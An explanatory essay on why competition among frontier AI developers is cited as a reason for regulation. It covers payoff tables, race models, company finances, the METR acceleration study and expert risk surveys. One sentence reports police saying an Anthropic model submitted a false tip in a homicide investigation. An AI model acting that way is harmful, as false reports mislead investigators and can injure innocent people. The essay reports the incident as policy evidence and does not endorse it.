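# Why competition among AI developers is used as an argument for regulation

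## The argument in outline

One common argument for regulating advanced AI is based on competition among frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each divides its money, staff and computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Safety work includes testing and research, and sometimes means delaying a release. Proponents argue that rivalry pushes every frontier developer to move faster, and devote less to safety, than it would choose to if it could be sure that the others were holding back too. They conclude that no company can solve this problem alone, and that the state therefore has to impose the same duties on all of them.

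Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each developer gains from speed.
2. Part of the possible harm from its models falls on other people.
3. A developer that slows down alone loses ground, while its rivals keep moving the frontier forward.
4. Its restraint is therefore costly to itself and buys the public little safety.
5. A safety rule must therefore bind every frontier developer.

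An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. In 2018, for example, more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars were recalled for a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians who had never bought the car. Harm to customers can reduce a carmaker's sales, but the carmaker bears pedestrians' losses only as far as courts or regulators make it pay. Similarly, AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their systems create, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

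Restraint is supposed to lower the hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If this rate depends mainly on the most capable models in existence, and several companies can build such models, a pause by one of them barely changes it. A pause by the leader might lower the rate until the next company catches up.

Externalities can arise without competition, since a monopolist would also spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. Competition adds a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. The companies are then among the losers, which is why some of them might welcome a rule.

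### Where the argument comes from

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the late stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

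A year later, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), three researchers at the company, developed this worry into an argument about incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. In most industries, customers, liability law and regulation push companies to sell safe products. The researchers expected all three to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on third parties, a large enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could pay, and in 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI. Competition then weakens whatever incentive remains. A company that cuts its safety work to go faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to do the same. They all end up in roughly the places they would have had anyway, but with riskier systems.

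Drug companies also compete to be first, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues (2019) think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Grey and Segerie (2025) judged in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI development still lacked such stabilising mechanisms.

The 2019 paper is more cautious than many of the people who cite it. Its analysis assumes that being first gives a company at least a moderate advantage. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold, since latecomers can copy the leader's research, and some studies of other industries find that they often do better. It also points out that a price war is a collective action problem too, but one that benefits consumers. Harm to the competitors is therefore no reason for a law, and the public has an interest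 here only because the companies would sacrifice safety to compete. The paper calls it "far from a foregone conclusion" that AI companies would in fact do so.

The argument reached a wide public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has drawn 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. They quoted OpenAI's own remark that the most advanced efforts might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use, and replied, "That point is now." They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to one.

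No lab paused, which Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes to competition, because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. A simpler explanation also fits the facts, which is that the companies did not think GPT-4's successors were dangerous enough to justify stopping. We cannot tell from this episode alone which explanation is right.

### Three remedies

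A company-level fix is a safety policy or pause that one developer adopts for itself. OpenAI's promise to step aside was one example, and it shows a weakness of such fixes, because the company that makes the promise also interprets it and can drop it. Euronews (2026) reported that the promise was missing from the new principles that OpenAI's chief executive set out in April 2026. Altman (2026) instead wrote in *Our principles* that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI efforts on serious safety problems before going further.

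Some people hope for a race to the top, in which a successful, careful company leads its rivals to copy its safety practices. If that happens, one company's restraint improves safety at other companies too, and the claim that it achieves little is wrong.

A voluntary agreement is a joint promise by several developers that no court or regulator can enforce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several forms, including testing one another's models, sharing reports of safety incidents, and pausing development when a model crosses an agreed danger threshold. Unlike a company-level fix, an agreement can cover all frontier developers, but each still can't be sure that the others are keeping their word. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's work as an employee, could reduce that doubt.

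A binding rule is a legal duty on all developers in its scope, with checks and penalties. Without ordering a halt, it could require pacing (holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match) instead of racing (developing at full speed). It could also require only certain tests before release. But Askell and colleagues warned that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risks to the public. Another danger is regulatory capture, in which rules come to be shaped by or for the firms they govern, at the expense of competitors or the public.

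### A two-company example

Which remedy is needed depends on what the companies stand to gain and lose, as a simple numerical example shows. Suppose that companies A and B each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to go carefully or fast. The numbers measure how well each company does by its own standards, counting profit, reputation and its own share of any disaster, but not harm to everyone else. A's result is listed first.

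| | B goes carefully | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes carefully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B goes carefully, A gets 3 by going carefully and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going carefully and 2 by going fast. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go fast and get 2, although each would get 3 if both went carefully.

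Trusting B does not change A's best choice. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will go carefully. Going carefully is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to A, and going fast is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Going fast is worth exactly 1 more whatever the value of *p*. Even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would get 4 by going fast and only 3 by going carefully. A penalty of more than 1 for going fast would make going carefully the better choice whatever B does.

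The result changes if the payoff for going fast while the other company is careful drops from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because customers punish a company that cuts corners or because the lead it wins is short. A then does best by matching B. If B goes carefully, A gets 3 by going carefully and 2.5 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by going carefully. There are two stable outcomes, both careful and both fast, because neither company can gain by changing course alone. This is an assurance game, sometimes called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

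Going carefully is still worth 1 + 2*p* to A, but going fast is now worth only 2 + 0.5*p*, so going carefully is worth more when *p* is above two thirds. A company that is 60 percent sure its rival will be careful will go fast, although it would much rather both were careful. At 70 percent, it will go carefully. Once each company can see that the other is being careful, neither has a reason to speed up, so no penalty is needed to keep them careful. The companies lack proof of each other's care, which inspection or an embedded evaluator might supply. A penalty can still help by reducing the trust required. For example, a penalty of 0.25 for going fast lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half.

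Askell and colleagues give a general version of this calculation. They list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate, by which they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development while still competing on research and products. Each corresponds to a quantity in the example:

- more trust in the rival (a higher *p*);
- a larger gain from joint care (the 3);
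- a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone (a higher 1);
- a smaller prize for going fast while the rival is careful (a lower 4);
- a worse result when both go fast (a lower 2).

They also note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt too, but not the reverse.

It is unsettled whether frontier developers are playing a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios assumed the former in the headline of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a report on a petition by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies for the means to slow development. Anthropic expressed the preferences of a player in an assurance game in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors). It said it expected to slow down or pause if other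 frontier developers verifiably did the same. But the essay also describes the incentive to defect quietly as "enormous", because a developer that continues while others pause could take the lead, which seems closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's statement is weak evidence of what it would do, because a company can easily state an intention without acting on it.

Developers may also have no common interest in slowing down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which each player earns 2 in a round if both choose the unsafe option, but only 1 if both choose the safe option. Under this order of payoffs, which game theorists call Deadlock, each player prefers the unsafe option, and both do better when both choose it. The game becomes a dilemma only because unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Over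 the whole game, joint safety is worth 59 to each player, while joint unsafe play is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, so joint safety is better once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. If real developers put their own risk below the equivalent figure, they have no shared reason to slow down, and the case for a rule rests only on harm to outsiders.

The example simplifies a good deal. Real companies, like those in formal race models, can choose among many speeds. They also interact repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate. Askell and colleagues therefore think that one-shot games tend to be too pessimistic.

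### Which steps need evidence

The first three steps are empirical, and general observations about competition are not enough to support them. The claim that developers gain from speed requires evidence that being first is worth a good deal and that followers cannot catch up cheaply. The claim about harm to others requires an estimate of how much of the cost stays outside the company after lawsuits and lost customers. The claim that a lone developer loses ground depends on how close its rivals are and whether they would continue at the same speed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition does not always reduce safety, and that its effects on matters such as evaluation and deployment timing have to be established in the setting under study.

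If moving faster gives developers an advantage and rivals carry on, it follows that a developer loses out by holding back. The claim that its restraint does little for public safety also requires the factual premise that the hazard rate depends on the frontier as a whole, not on how careful each company is.

The last step of the argument depends on evidence as well as logic. If restraint by one developer achieves little, then restraint has to cover all the developers that could take its place at the frontier, but it does not follow that a law is needed. Supporters of a law must also show that the companies cannot secure one another's restraint by agreement, which is much more plausible if they face a prisoner's dilemma than if they face an assurance game. They must also show that a government can write a sensible rule and apply it to every company that matters, including those that are based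 abroad or could move there.

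## What pushes every frontier developer to move fast

The argument for a common rule assumes that pressures to move fast would act on almost anyone running a frontier developer. If one company moved fast only because its founders liked speed, regulators could deal with that company alone. The main possible sources of pressure are customers, investors, the market for researchers, the use of AI in AI research, and government. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. That evidence may not apply to rivals with different owners and sources of income.

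### Customers

A business that uses one company's model can often switch to another's with modest changes to its software. A developer whose model falls behind therefore has to release a better one, cut its price or lose sales.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 fit this account loosely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. But quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes part of the slowdown to users who disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Mowshowitz also mentions problems over data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so we cannot tell how much model quality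 mattered.

Anthropic also told investors that contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions had lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may be the reason. The sum is only about 3.5 percent of the quarter's revenue.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at approximately 900 percent. On the usual definition, this means that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. In a market growing this quickly, a developer that falls behind mostly loses growth it would otherwise have had.

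Rival AI developers compete for the same customers. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so OpenAI has been losing ground to Anthropic even while growing fast. Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. That is a quick schedule, but a company can release several versions from one generation of models, and the number of releases doesn't show how thoroughly Google tested each one.

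How much a company gains by releasing first depends on how long customers stay. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary economics paper, Qi (2026) represents this gain by α, the market share of the company that releases first. If α is one half, the order of release makes no difference, and if α is close to 1, the first company gets almost the whole market. For example, when α is 0.7 and two companies are about to release on the same day, either could raise its share from 50 to 70 percent by releasing a day earlier.

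Qi assumes such an advantage but does not measure it. The reasons people give for it are in some tension. If customers switch easily, a company has to keep up constantly, but no single release wins it much for long. An early release is worth more if customers build their software around one model and find it hard to switch, but then a slightly better rival is less of a threat. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) put Anthropic ahead of its rivals but warned that the lead "could be fleeting".

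### Investors and spending commitments

Frontier developers order computing power years before they need it. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo describes these commitments as spread over the next two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments outside that total.

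At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the $895.4 billion equals roughly 13 years' worth. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. These plans make sense only if sales keep growing a great deal. If a long pause cost the company sales, it would presumably still have to pay most of the bills.

Ordering too little computing power is also expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Together with $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations, this turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. A developer that expects demand to grow therefore has good reason to commit early, and it then needs that growth to pay for its commitments.

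Spending commitments on data centres put a developer under pressure to earn revenue, but it needs a more capable model every few months only if customers will not pay enough for the models it already has. The same data centres can run existing models for more customers or run safety tests. Customers may well not pay enough when a rival offers something better, but this is much less clear if every developer slows down together.

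Axios reported that Google intended to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, analysts argued that being first could be decisive, because investors might not want to buy into two such large offerings at once. The companies thus compete for capital as well as customers. Success in one market helps in the other, since revenue pays for the computing power that helps build the next model.

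### Researchers

Few people have trained a frontier model, and those who have can choose among several employers. If they prefer to work with the best models and the most computing power, a company that falls behind may lose the people it needs to catch up. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers are evidence that companies compete fiercely for researchers, but not that any company cut its safety work to keep them.

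Staff can also push a company to be more careful. In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers called for a slower pace after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The petition by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies is another example of staff pressure for caution. A developer may have trouble keeping researchers who consider it reckless, so the net effect of the labour market on safety is uncertain.

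### AI that speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, measured on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

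The estimate depends on the method used. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, and messier research may not have sped up as much. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

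A faster pace does not by itself make a lead compound, because the lead can grow in capability while staying the same in time. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If each makes one unit of progress a month, the leader is three units ahead. Once AI has doubled the pace of both, the leader is six units ahead, but the other company still needs only three months to reach where the leader is now.

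For the lead to grow in time as well, the leader would have to turn it into something the follower lacks, such as more revenue or computing power. The lead would shrink if the follower could copy the leader's methods or use the leader's published models in its own research. Anthropic seems to take copying seriously. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and explained that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

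The incentive to hurry depends more on whether companies think leads might compound than on whether they do. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. A company that considers this even fairly likely has a strong reason not to be three months behind. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

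Anthropic has its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which Cotra summarises as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. On November 2, 2026, the company told investors that it might "imminently meet" this threshold, and on November 10 it announced that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. METR measured the effect at one company. OpenAI and Google have the same motive to automate their research, but how much this has sped them up has to be inferred.

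### Government

Huamani and Chan point out that the leading companies could slow down at any time, but have been competing with the approval of a White House that does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. The Trump administration has long favoured light regulation of AI for the same reason. This removes a restraint and gives every American developer a respectable reason to move fast. It probably matters less than money, because the companies would still have customers to win even if the White House had no view.

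Government is a large customer, so a developer can also lose revenue by showing restraint. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused a condition that it allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

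This is a documented case of a developer being penalised for a limit it had set itself. However, the limit concerned how customers may use a model, not how fast the company develops new ones, and the government did not penalise Anthropic for testing too long.

### What the pressure has changed

Fewer effects on safety work have been documented than the strength of these incentives might suggest. In the best-known case, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that, according to people familiar with OpenAI's testing, staff and outside groups had only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. The newspaper linked the change to competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

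Both accounts could be true. A company that automates its tests may learn as much in a week as it once did in a month. But people discover some dangerous abilities only after working with a model for a while, and automation does little to shorten that work. The report is fairly good evidence that OpenAI cut testing time, but weaker evidence that its models became less safe as a result.

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. According to Qi's second-hand account, the company sped up its response by moving resources from planned products, not from safety work. The episode is a clear example of one developer's progress hurrying another, but it does not prove that competition cut safety spending.

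In one documented case, competition has also had the less familiar effect of reducing what the public can learn about a possible danger. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check most of the key evidence behind them because Anthropic redacted it, fearing that rivals would use it. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped a promise to pause, and its chief scientist argued that restraint by one company would not help if its rivals carried on.

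Other effects of competition are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. A developer may choose not to start a long safety study, or may decide to release a model despite an unclear test result, without leaving a record outsiders could find. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that such decisions are rare.

### Pressure in the other direction

OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is the clearest case of a company accepting a commercial cost and citing safety. Altman announced the decision in a September interview with Fortune. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his explanation that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it as a private company. OpenAI stepped back while Anthropic went ahead, which suggests that competition for capital leaves developers some choice.

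Altman's own statement is the only evidence of the motive for postponing the share sale, and a private company can still raise money from private investors. Postponing the sale also doesn't slow the training of any model. Altman supported a slower pace of development that weekend and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", but added that progress would remain rapid. According to Huamani and Chan, Altman acknowledged that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have significant costs, but considered them worthwhile. Berkowitz observes that it remained to be seen whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant and would follow through.

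Unsafe products can also cost their makers money. Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) mentioned the incident when the company was about to sell its shares. Anthropic's list of risks to its reputation and finances runs to about 90 pages and includes models that act harmfully without human intervention. Business customers in particular have reason to avoid a supplier whose products embarrass them.

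These costs are likely to discourage small and visible failures more than very large ones. Askell and colleagues point out that some disasters would be too large for a developer to pay for, and Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion in damage, at least three quarters of the loss would fall on other people, however strict the courts were.

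Companies also differ in how they can respond to pressure to move fast. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot easily force the company to speed up, although they can sell their shares or decline to buy more. Google can fund AI from its advertising business, so it depends less on raising new money but can also keep up a race for longer.

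These differences fit the claim that competition makes caution harder for every developer but leaves each some choice about how cautious to be. They count against the stronger claim that competition dictates what every developer does. Even Anthropic, with its unusual constitution, does not intend to slow down much by itself. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it will admit embedded evaluators even if other developers do not, but expects the rest of its plan for pacing to apply across the industry.

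### How experts rate competition as a risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts answered anonymously, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their answers, a procedure known as the Delphi method. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

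Under business as usual, competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity over the next five years, tying with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest score of any risk. The study's experts put the probability that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, at 16.6 percent, with a confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6 percent. If governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate fell to about 7 percent, one of the largest drops in the study.

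Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high starting estimates also have more room to fall, so that drop may not mean the problem is unusually easy to reduce. They did not specify what the pragmatic efforts would be, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind, and we cannot tell from the study whether a binding rule would work better than a voluntary agreement.

The high ranking also depends on how the question was asked. Participants rated severity only for risks on which they had relevant knowledge, and people who study a danger may be especially worried about it. When each expert picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The researchers add that the participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a proven record, and that such specialists often assign extreme outcomes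 higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The experts in the study rated users and affected members of the public as highly to extremely vulnerable across nearly all 24 risks. They rated developers of general-purpose AI as moderately to highly vulnerable for most risks, because they could face lawsuits, damage to their reputations and action by regulators. They gave these developers, along with governments and regulators, the main responsibility for preventing the harm.

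## Why rivals choose more speed than they would jointly want

Competition speeds up most industries, usually to the public's benefit. It is a problem in AI only if each developer's best choice is faster than the pace that would be best for all of them, or for everyone else. The two-company example had this result because of the payoffs in its table. Race models derive the payoffs from assumptions about what a company gains by moving faster and what it risks, so they can also show when the problem is severe and when it disappears.

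### The winner's trade-off

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out one of the simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

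A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all *n* teams have chosen the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But its chance of disaster if it wins also rises by *ε*, and it wins with probability 1/*n*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

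With five teams, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Each team wins one time in five, so its expected payoff is 0.08. If all five chose complete safety, each would still win one time in five, but its expected payoff would be 0.2.

With only two teams and the same values of *µ* and *e*, both choose complete safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about the safety of the AI it would build if it won, while its gain from skimping on safety does not shrink in the same way.

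Armstrong and colleagues' more surprising result is that information about capability can increase the danger. A team that learns it is weak may cut safety to make up for it. If all capabilities are public, the leading team cuts safety just far enough to keep the runner-up from competing, so a narrow lead means a dangerous AI. For *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

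| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Neither pattern always holds. When each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that unless small leads decide the race, public information is less risky than private information, because rivals who can see that they are far apart compete less.

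These results matter for remedies that rely on openness. An evaluator embedded in a company can reassure rivals that the company is being careful. But if the evaluator reveals that a rival is only weeks behind, both companies might hurry.

### Whether more companies make it worse

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of what the economists call doom but delays AGI. They assume that companies see enormous value in being first and that carelessly built AGI could be catastrophic for everyone.

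When more companies split a fixed pool of industry resources, each spends a larger share of its budget on speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in doom. This seems similar to Armstrong and colleagues' model, since a company with a small chance of winning has less use for safety than for speed.

When more than a critical number of companies compete, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. In an announcement by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This may be why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. They may also believe that their own company is the most careful.

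*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents an extreme version of this reasoning. In this version, a catastrophe destroys both rivals no matter who causes it, so the risk cancels out of each rival's decision about whether to race, and raising it deters neither. Real companies would have somewhat more reason for restraint if they believed their own speed made a disaster more likely.

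Extra resources always bring AGI closer. They also make it more dangerous if the number of companies is above the critical number, but can make it safer if there are fewer, because each company can then do more safety work alongside its capability research. A government that restricted computing power in a market with few developers might therefore increase the risk from the AGI they eventually built.

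Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes gain by committing to slower, safer development. If its rivals believe it will keep that commitment even after they slow down, they slow down too, and the lower risk of doom benefits every company. The company that made the commitment gives up some of its chance of winning, so it comes out ahead only if its rivals slow down enough.

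*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of companies. In its model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and a disaster happens if the least restricted version crosses an unknown threshold. Two developers are typically the worst case, although in most models two are better than many. With *N* developers, the gain from loosening the restrictions slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The gain falls because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins in a crowded field.

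All developers in this model end up equally reckless, even if some fear disaster much more than others. The danger depends on the least restricted technology, so a more careful developer would fall behind without making anyone safer. The developer that most wants to win determines how cautious they can all be. This supports the claim that a safety rule has to cover every frontier developer.

The disagreement about the number of rivals matters more for merger policy than for the case for a common rule, because in all of these models rivals take at least as much risk as a single developer would.

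### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how far rivals might exceed the speed they would jointly want in one scenario. Three companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each company puts half of its computing power into capability research, and the period lasts 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took the last two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrative.

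Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn, which lowers the hazard rate at each later stage. Gan measures this benefit by the "value of a month", the fall in cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) when development takes one month longer. A value of 1 percent means that cumulative hazard falls by 0.01, which lowers the total risk by nearly one percentage point when that risk is small, and by less when it is large.

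If the three companies decided together, they would accept another month of delay whenever it was worth at least 0.25 percent of their payoff. That is how much value the payoff loses by arriving a month later, at an interest rate of 3 percent a year.

A company that decides alone requires the value of a month to be much higher before it slows down. If it slows down by a month while the other two carry on, the hazard falls by only a third of that value, and the company ignores the benefit to the others. It would therefore require a value of 0.75 percent even if speed had no effect on who won. Each month of delay also lowers its expected payoff by about 2.5 percent, because it becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. Since slowing down alone achieves only a third of a month's value, this loss is multiplied by three and adds another 7.5 percent to the value it requires.

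| Part of the value a lone company requires | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Harm to the other companies | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.50 |
| **Total** | **8.25** |

The companies therefore race through the period in 18 months, although they would jointly prefer to take 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent.

The share of this 69-point difference due to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. If speed stops affecting who wins, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the difference. But if each company first has to count all of the hazard its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then explains only the remaining 39 percent of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. Neither figure is the true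 share, because the contest and the uncounted hazard make each other's effects stronger.

If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a lone company requires a value of only 1.7 percent a month, and the difference in risk between racing and the joint choice shrinks to 21 percentage points. On average, the contest accounts for 44 percent of that difference, and the harm to other companies accounts for more.

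Gan derived the 7.5 percent from an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then worked out how strong the contest had to be to make this their best choice. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two parts cannot explain. The required strength is not extreme, since a company a year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three were level. But the result is sensitive to that strength. If timing mattered half as much, companies would put about 8 percent of their computing power into research and the risk would fall to 49 percent.

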